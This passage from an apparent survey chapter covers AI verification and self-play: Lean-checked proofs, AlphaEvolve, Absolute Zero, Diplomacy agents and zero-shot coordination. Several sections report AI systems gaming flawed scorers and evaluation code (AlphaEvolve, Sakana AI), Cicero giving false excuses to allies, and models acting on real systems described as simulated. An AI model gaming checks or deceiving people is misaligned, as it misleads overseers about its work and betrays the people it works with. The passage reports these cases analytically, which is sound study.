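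The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several kernels, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. The code also proves the corresponding statement for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It does not cover the still broader families that mathematicians often include in the "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

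For the four-dimensional sphere, the machine check covered a smaller part of what OpenAI released. Under the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Smoothness is a stronger condition, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains with the function y = x³. This function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is continuous everywhere and not smooth at zero, where its tangent is vertical. Refuting the conjecture requires finding a space that has a continuous match with the sphere but no smooth one.

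In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model constructed such spaces. The Lean theorem is the negation of the conjecture, so it establishes that at least one such space exists. Its proof rules out a smooth match for one construction by counting "monopoles", which are solutions to certain equations on the space. The lead paper reaches the same conclusion using an invariant called Khovanov homology. The Lean proof doesn't cover that argument or the claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

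In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the Khovanov argument, which follows a programme Morrison helped develop. That route had no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked that it might be nonsense and began a public project to write one.

These results show how far a system can go when a reliable verifier can check an argument too long for anyone to read. They do not show that self-play alone can settle famous problems, because Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing and Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks.

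### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right but is false, because it ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

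Nobody could prove Buzzard's version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A misstatement that is easier to prove than the original is harder to notice. If someone writes a theorem with an assumption that no object satisfies, Lean will accept a proof of it, but the theorem won't apply to any object.

A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the result people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Buzzard's count, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

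Reading the statement can be a large job. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for errors that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a group off the list, but a proof is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that the list includes too much.

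There is less doubt about the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because it is short and predates the proof. Maier also reports an independent check on its meaning. Combined with earlier formal work, the proof yields Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

### Whether to trust the axioms and the checker

For much of the twentieth century, logicians tried to derive mathematics from as few axioms as possible. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) recalls Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. The Riemann proof and the Poincaré disproof use only Lean's three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians pick an element from a collection without giving a rule for doing so.

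The axioms could in principle contradict one another, in which case Lean could prove anything. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a kernel with a proof of its consistency, but that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

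Consistent axioms may still leave a question open. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians could add an axiom that settles it, just as Go can be played under more than one rule set. Lean could then check what follows from the new axiom, but no proof checker can establish whether they should add it.

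This difficulty does not arise for the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose Lean has checked a proof of it. If the hypothesis were false, some whole number above 5040 would violate Robin's inequality, and a finite calculation could confirm the violation. The hypothesis could then be proved both true and false in Lean. So anyone who accepts that Lean's axioms are consistent has to accept the hypothesis, whatever they think of the axiom of choice.

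Kernels are programs too, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the failure to a different bug in each kernel, both since fixed.

A checker's bugs matter more when an AI system searches for anything the checker will accept, because an exploit earns the same reward as a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked to. The worry that one might led him to build the verified kernel that the community then used on the Riemann proof. Programmers can find a flaw in a kernel, like a bug in a chess program, without measuring anything, and a second kernel written from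 the same rules will usually expose it.

### Whether the result is worth having

A correct proof may add little to mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Buzzard had been leading a multi-year project to do the same. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The theorem already had a proof from Andrew Wiles's work in the 1990s, though the Lean code removes any remaining doubt about it.

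In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medalists made a broader complaint in a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

The history of such problems supports them. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected that whoever proved it would have to understand the primes much better. A 17-million-line proof with no comments separates proving a result from understanding it, at least for now. Alpöge himself says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. The Conjecturer's tangled theorems are a small example of the same problem, since they scored well on a measure that no longer matched what people wanted.

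The medallists are right that a certificate isn't an explanation, but mathematicians have often had a proof first and understood it properly later. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and each of them now holds without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Knowing that an argument works also makes it worth studying. Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the ideas (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), while Alpöge expects the proof to become far simpler. The Poincaré disproof has already given Morrison a reason to return to an approach from an earlier career.

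On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Alpöge's argument was the one people could rely on, even though they couldn't read it. A proof checker establishes that a precisely stated claim follows from the axioms, and this result needs no further test against the world.

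## Software, where running the program is the test

A proof checker such as Lean only has to establish that a statement follows from the axioms. People want a program to do something when it runs, such as sort a list or route a delivery van, and the most direct way to test whether it does is to run it.

Programming languages have exact rules, so an AI system that runs a program during training is working with the program itself. If the program sorts a list of names on a training server, it has produced a sorted list, and the same instructions will sort names on a customer's laptop. By contrast, a robot that takes a step in simulation hasn't moved along a real corridor.

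The program's surroundings are less certain. A program may read files, wait for other machines or respond to people, and the training environment has to supply some version of each. The program also has to be correct on inputs that nobody tried, and fast enough on whatever machine runs it.

### Some inputs, every input, and speed

Binary search finds a name in an alphabetical list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. The obvious formula for the midpoint between two positions is (low + high) / 2. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which limits them to a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If both positions are around 1.5 billion, their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number. The formula works on any list with fewer than about a billion entries, so ordinary tests pass. Java's standard library contained this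 mistake for about nine years, until 2006.

Tests like these show only how a program behaves on the inputs someone chose. Trying every pair of 32-bit numbers would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second. Showing that a program is correct on every input usually requires an argument. For example, the formula low + (high − low) / 2 gives the same midpoint and never produces a number larger than high, so it can't exceed the limit. Lean can check such arguments if someone has formally stated what the program should do.

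A program's speed depends on the chip it runs on, because chips differ in how much data they can keep close to the processor. Timings also vary from run to run, so the program with the best time among many will usually look faster than it is. Timing that program again removes this bias and may take only seconds.

Google DeepMind made all of these checks on FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the central calculation in language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system of that name rewrote the low-level code that a compiler had produced for one model running on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. During the search, the team compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. When run on the hardware, that version sped up the routine by 32 per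 cent. The experts' conclusion doesn't depend on the chip's speed, but the speedup might not carry over to a different chip or even a different model.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve needs a working program, however crude, and a scoring function. The user supplies both and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may change. The system then repeats four steps.

1. **Propose.** It picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with changes, written as passages of code to find and passages to put in their place.
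2. **Run.** It applies the changes and runs the new program.
3. **Score.** The scoring function returns one or more numbers. Users can put small, easy tests first, so that bad programs drop out cheaply.
4. **Keep.** It stores promising programs in the database with their scores, and draws on them for later prompts. It also keeps some variety, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that a later one needs.

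AlphaEvolve accumulates progress in the database without training its language models, whereas AlphaZero's training changed its network. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For the next 56 years, nobody found a method that took fewer multiplications, worked for ordinary or complex numbers, and could be reused, level by level, on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, using complex numbers.

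Starting from a standard optimiser, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods, and that program found this one. Each program's score combined the fewest multiplications in any method it found with how often it reached that number from random starting points. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help exploration and a penalty that pulled the numbers in the method towards whole and half numbers. The scorer then rounded them so that the method would be exact rather than a close approximation.

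In this case, a finite calculation can show that a method is correct on every input. Doubling one matrix doubles the product, and multiplying the sum of two matrices by a third gives the sum of their separate products with it. Methods of this type share those properties, so a method is correct for all matrices if it is correct for every pair in which each matrix has a single 1 and fifteen zeros. There are only 16 × 16 = 256 such pairs.

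Using only 48 multiplications doesn't necessarily make the method faster, however. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so Strassen's method, which uses 49 ordinary multiplications, takes less computation for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers.

Two earlier DeepMind systems used AlphaZero's methods on similar problems. AlphaTensor, in 2022, treated the search for multiplication methods as a single-player game. It found a 4 × 4 method that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaDev, in 2023, built sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and some of them went into a standard C++ library. Routines for very short lists are easy to test completely. For example, three numbers can fall into only 13 orders, counting ties, so 13 tests cover every case for a program that only compares and moves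 them.

Theory has since moved well past these results. Strassen's method multiplies n × n matrices in a number of operations that grows as n^2.81, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method recursively lowers the exponent to 2.79. Researchers already knew of impractical methods with an exponent near 2.37. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower exponent. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) had expected a proof of this kind to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

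AlphaEvolve has become an ordinary engineering tool. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is regularly used to design TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and that it cut the extra data Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20 per cent. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how another team used it to speed up code that calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. In that team's loop, a program has to be both correct and highly ranked to enter the program database.

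### Self-play on programming puzzles

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people give it, while *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a form of self-play in which one language model both writes programming puzzles and solves them.

Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with the input [3, 1, 3]. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns [1, 3]. The system can turn these into three kinds of puzzle. It can show the model the program and the input and ask for the output. It can show the program and the output and ask for an input that would produce it. Running the program confirms that [1, 3] and [3, 1, 1] are both correct answers. Or it can show examples of inputs and outputs, ask for the program, and test the answer on examples it held back.

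The interpreter supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them. It also rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on different runs. The model gets one reward for solving puzzles and another for creating them. The reward for creating a puzzle is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise rises with difficulty. This is similar to the reward for the Conjecturer that Bailey and colleagues trained to pose theorems.

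The coding version of Absolute Zero used no selected problems for training, but did slightly better on average than the comparison models, which had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 of them. However, it started from Qwen2.5, a model that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. The comparison therefore shows that self-play can replace a curated set of exercises, which is a much weaker claim than that it can teach a model to program from nothing, as AlphaZero learned chess.

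Running a Python program always shows what it returns, but not whether the puzzle was worth solving, and a similar reward led the Conjecturer to write tangled theorems. With commercial software, customers also often can't say exactly what they want until they see a version that does something else.

### Programs that pass a flawed test

A program can pass a test with ten cases by storing the ten answers. Programmers rarely do this on purpose, but a search that rewards passing can produce such a program if the stored answers are easier to find than a real solution.

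Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran into this problem when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal was to find an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, that came as close as possible to some ideal. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area could have got any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two.

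In some runs, AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. One weakness was in checks that a function was never negative, because the code could test only a finite set of points. Suppose it tests 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at each of those points, even though it is negative everywhere between them.

Tolerances cause similar trouble. If a scorer treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a billionth, points packed into a cluster narrower than that will count as equally far from any other point. Terence Tao, who worked on the study, described AlphaEvolve in *math discovery at scale* as extremely good at finding such weaknesses, including scoring that allowed degenerate solutions or was too forgiving of approximate ones.

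In all of these cases, the mathematics was exact and the computer ran the scoring code as written. But the scoring code only approximated the mathematical definition, and the search found places where the two differed. An exact domain can therefore have an approximate verifier, with much the same consequences as an approximate simulator.

Fixing a scorer can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints they had left unstated and which scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes the mathematicians' role as designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics and proving that a pattern in the test cases holds in general.

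AI systems can now do some of that proving. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In their version, coordinates are whole numbers that wrap round at a prime p, so three-dimensional space has p³ points. AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for any suitable prime, and they scored it on many large primes. One of its constructions contains at most 697 of the 2,197 points when p is 13.

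A construction that works for many primes may still fail for others, so the researchers gave constructions to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived formulas for their sizes and proved the formulas correct. AlphaProof translated one of these proofs into Lean. The proof for four dimensions used more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers checked it by hand.

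Tests of speed can have the same weakness. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote GPU programs and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions. Outside programmers tried them and found that one was about three times slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. These programs probably reused memory that still held the reference program's correct answers, so they could pass while doing little of the calculation.

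The measured time may have been accurate, but the program hadn't done the task. People exposed the error within days because they could download the programs and run them with a better test. It is harder to check whether a simulated material exists only because of an error in the simulation.

### Fewer operations and faster programs

The discrete Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how much of each of N frequencies the signal contains. Calculating this directly takes about N² operations, or a trillion for a million samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N, or 20 million. The FFT runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*).

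In October 2026, OpenAI released a method that needs very slightly fewer operations. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but "of absolutely no practical value, for now", and wondered whether the saving would grow. Within weeks, people working online with AI tools increased it, and Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, increased it a little further. On 24 November, OpenAI proved almost exactly how many operations are necessary in a standard theoretical model.

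The table gives the most that each result could save on a million samples, ignoring constant factors.

| Result | Operations for N samples | Largest saving on a million samples |
|---|---|---|
| FFT, 1965 | N log N | – |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | N (log N)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | about 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| Yao and Liu | N (log N)^0.99698 | less than 1 per cent |
| OpenAI, 24 November 2026 | close to N √(log N) | about 78 per cent |

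Even the last figure doesn't mean that anyone can run a Fourier transform four times faster. OpenAI's November result is about *linear circuits*, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two values, and it measures only the number of gates. As Maier points out, this count excludes moving data and fetching it from memory, which dominate the running time of real FFT programs. OpenAI published no implementation.

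The circuits can also use weights of any size, with perfect precision. Real chips usually keep at most about 16 significant digits and round off the rest. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that N log N gates are necessary if no weight is larger than one. Circuits that beat this bound therefore need larger weights, which can magnify rounding errors.

Yao and Liu's model is closer to a computer, because it also counts the work of looking things up in arrays and preparing the weights. But it too assumes exact arithmetic, and its constant factors are enormous. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of AI's recent algorithms "galactic", meaning that they save work only at sizes nobody will ever use. The related method for multiplying whole numbers, which he explains, arranges data in a grid and saves work only when the grid has a great many dimensions and there is a large batch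 of such grids. The smallest job that Yao and Liu's version is built to speed up has 21^11640 dimensions, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and each further dimension doubles the amount of data.

Theorists have good reason to care anyway. OpenAI's October method for whole-number multiplication improved the exponent of the logarithm by only 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey, who helped develop the previous best method, called this a huge gap in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). For long enough numbers, it outweighs all the improvements that people had made since 1971. Numbers that long are far beyond what any computer could store, but the theorem is about all lengths.

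Lean has checked both Yao and Liu's theorem and OpenAI's November bounds. These are discoveries about circuits or idealised machines with stated rules, which are exact domains. For someone who wants a faster scanner, the same circuits are only a rough model of a chip, mainly because they leave out the time it takes to move data. AlphaEvolve's change to how a routine for training Google's Gemini models divides large matrices into pieces was much less impressive as theory, but the researchers timed it on real TPUs, including on matrix shapes they had kept out of the search. The routine ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

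### Outside the training environment

Some programs run in conditions that nobody can reproduce exactly. Google's scheduler assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have processing power that no job can use. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for ranking machines, and scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed records of past jobs. The simulator could calculate exactly how a rule would have handled those jobs, but future jobs might be different.

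They tested the winning rule on more recent records, then deployed it across all of Google's data centres, where they found that it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, in line with the simulator's results. A mistaken rule would have wasted capacity but couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler excluded such machines before the rule ranked the rest.

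When the training environment does match the one where a model is used, its skills transfer with no loss, which is useful to engineers but can be dangerous to others. A command that breaks into a practice server also breaks into a company's server with the same flaw, whether or not the model correctly identifies the server as real. Anthropic's 2026 incident reports describe models acting on real systems that their instructions had called simulated.

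## Diplomacy and cooperative games, with exact rules and unknown people

A server's code determines how the server responds to a command, but not how people respond to one another. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players all write orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them simultaneously. The rules determine the result of every combination of orders, so a program can apply them as exactly as the rules of chess.

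But a player can rarely get far alone. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player. That player has to name the exact move being supported. The attack's success can therefore depend on what they expected the attacker to do, which the rules do not determine.

### What self-play guarantees against any opponent

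In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Suppose self-play reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, and the first player's average result is v. By definition, the second player can't do better by switching strategies. Since the first player loses only what the second gains, the first player still gets at least v against any opponent, including people the program has never played. In a balanced game v is an even score, so the program cannot lose on average.

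In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. This strategy doesn't exploit someone who always plays rock, but a player can use it safely without knowing anything about the opponent. AlphaZero could therefore learn Go and chess only by playing itself, although KataGo's defeats show that training can stop well short of an equilibrium.

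The argument fails when players share an interest, because a partner who changes strategy can lower both scores. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games between a program and a person. When the person errs, the program gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but both players get 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

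The guarantee also does not hold with three or more players, even if the game is zero-sum overall. Self-play from scratch still produced a superhuman program for six-player poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this worked because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise, they collide and each scores −5.

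One network controls both drivers, and before training it happens to keep left 52 per cent of the time. Keeping left then scores 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × (−5) = −1.88 on average, while keeping right scores 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × (−5) = −2.12. Training makes the better choice more likely, which widens the gap, and soon the network always keeps left and scores 1 at every meeting. On a road where people keep right, the same network would score −5 at every meeting.

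More training wouldn't have helped, because the network already had the highest possible score. A network that started at 48 per cent would have learned to keep right and earned the same score. The road and its mirror image are the same game, so nobody can work out from the rules which side people use.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) ran a larger version with ten agents driving around a grid. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent did badly when it was moved from one kind of group to the other.

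The researchers then gave a new agent 20 observations of the group it was about to join, two for each driver, and added a term to its training that rewarded agreement with those observations. This was enough for self-play to settle on driving on the right, as the group did. Imitating the 20 observations without self-play didn't work, because they were far too few to learn to drive from. The agent learned to drive from hundreds of thousands of simulated episodes and needed the observations only to select a convention.

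Most conventions have more than two options. In another of their experiments, a speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. If each landmark has its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and pairs trained separately could not understand each other.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for a shared reward.

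The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, about 16 games in each, and trained a network to imitate them. They then put this imitator into the simulator as part of the environment and trained an agent to work with it. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of agents. All three agents then played with a second imitator, trained on separate recordings. The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves, but they did far worse with this new partner than the agent trained with the first imitator did.

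Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapted. In the most cramped kitchen, self-play agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would wait for soup from it while its human partner filled the other one.

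However, adding an imitation person makes a simulator inexact, because the imitation can behave differently from real people. Carroll and colleagues think this is why their agent had no clear advantage in two kitchens, where the imitation was poor. They also tried a planning program that relied on the imitation person's exact choices, but it got stuck in loops when paired with the second imitation.

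People may also want something that the game doesn't reward. The 2023 paper *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a person who dislikes onions and only wants to make tomato soup. In the paper's example, an agent trained with varied partners, all trying to maximise the score, ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

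### Diplomacy from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. They used the "no-press" form of Diplomacy, in which players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

In a two-player variant, where the zero-sum guarantee applies, DORA averaged a score of 78 per cent against top human players, after a correction for luck. It still fell short of an equilibrium strategy, since an opponent trained to exploit it won about 90 per cent of games.

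With seven players, an equal share of the score is 14.3 per cent. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, averaged 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1 per cent. DORA was therefore a strong player, but mainly when the other players were also DORAs. Even then, they had to come from the same training run. When one DORA played with six copies of a version trained from a different random start, it scored only between 3 and 8 per cent, whichever version was alone.

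They attribute this to the need for allies' orders to match. Two allies can often choose which of them attacks and which supports, and either arrangement works if both expect it. A player who follows a different arrangement from their ally wastes the turn. DORA's simulator contained every rule of Diplomacy but no information about which conventions people follow.

### Anchoring self-play to human games

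Starting from human games and then continuing with ordinary self-play doesn't solve the problem, because the agent gradually drifts away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept a penalty for drifting in place throughout training. Each simulated player tries to maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

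Here u(π) is the expected score from strategy π, τ is a network's imitation of human play, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy gives each order a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the order's expected score.

Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. The simulated player chooses B about 23 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent with λ at 0.01. A large λ therefore produces players who resemble people but make somewhat better choices, while a small one produces players who mostly pursue the score. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values and uses a very small λ for its own moves.

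The researchers tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. One version of Diplodocus averaged 27 per cent and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and ranked 32nd. The gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the results are too noisy to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. A simpler agent, trained to do as well as possible against the imitation of human play, averaged 23 per cent, so most of the improvement over DORA may have come from having human data at all.

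Cicero, also from Meta, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. Self-play would almost certainly never have produced English, so Cicero learned from 125,261 human games, about a third of which included messages. It predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation, chose a plan, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, who were not told they were playing an AI system, its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

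### Discoveries about a game and its players

Human data kept these agents close to human play, but they still found strategies that surprised experts. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus built mostly fleets when playing Germany, traditionally a land power. This left its border with France weak. Most people playing France didn't take the chance to attack, because a German navy didn't seem to threaten them.

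The German opening is a discovery about how people play France as much as about Diplomacy. The rules allow France to attack, and people would probably learn to do so if the opening became popular. Move 37 in Go doesn't have this weakness, because a sound move remains sound whatever the opponent has learned. Cicero had an excuse that also depended on what the other player had learned. After a move that an ally was bound to resent, it would often apologise for not having seen their message in time. Allies tended to forgive it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on the same person again.

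Zijlstra adopted one of Diplodocus's ideas. When under attack, he now pushes towards areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, instead of protecting his home centres first. He still avoids the German opening, which makes the whole game depend on how one neighbour behaves.

### Partners who have never met

The general problem is *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together. Several methods attempt it without human data. Other-Play randomly relabels equivalent parts of the game, such as left and right, during training so that conventions based on arbitrary labels stop working. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to attend to the same prominent objects, which a stranger would also notice. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*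 (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) blocks off some of a game's states during training to expose the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner, and reports strong results with people.

The largest recent advance came from general-purpose language models. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. The models could test a program only against itself, but were told to make it work with partners written by someone else. In one kitchen from a harder version of Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with themselves and 36 with agents from other training runs. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with programs it had written in separate sessions.

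The researchers also used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. The table gives average scores with four kinds of partner. The last is a bot that follows conventions published by human players.

| Player | Itself | Separate runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot using published conventions |
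|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |

The agents in the first row cooperate almost perfectly with one another but fail with a partner that plays as many people do, so agreement between separate training runs is weak evidence about people. Off-belief learning, which limits what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves, does much better with the bots trained on human games but hardly better with the bot that follows published conventions.

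Fable's results don't show that a simulator alone is enough, because the model had already learned from human writing. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results fully, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs beat every earlier method in them. But a model can know much about what people expect from a partner without having read about a particular kitchen. Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with live human partners, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe cooperation with people in real settings.

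Without human data, researchers have made much progress in making separately trained agents compatible with one another, and some progress in making them compatible with people in small games. Where conventions are truly arbitrary, an agent has to learn them from people, either beforehand or by watching its partner during play. It may not need to learn much, since a written guide raised Fable's score with the convention-following bot by more than five points. But the guide didn't raise its score with the bots trained on human games, so the information also has to come from the right people.

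## Protein folding, a forecast drawn from self-play

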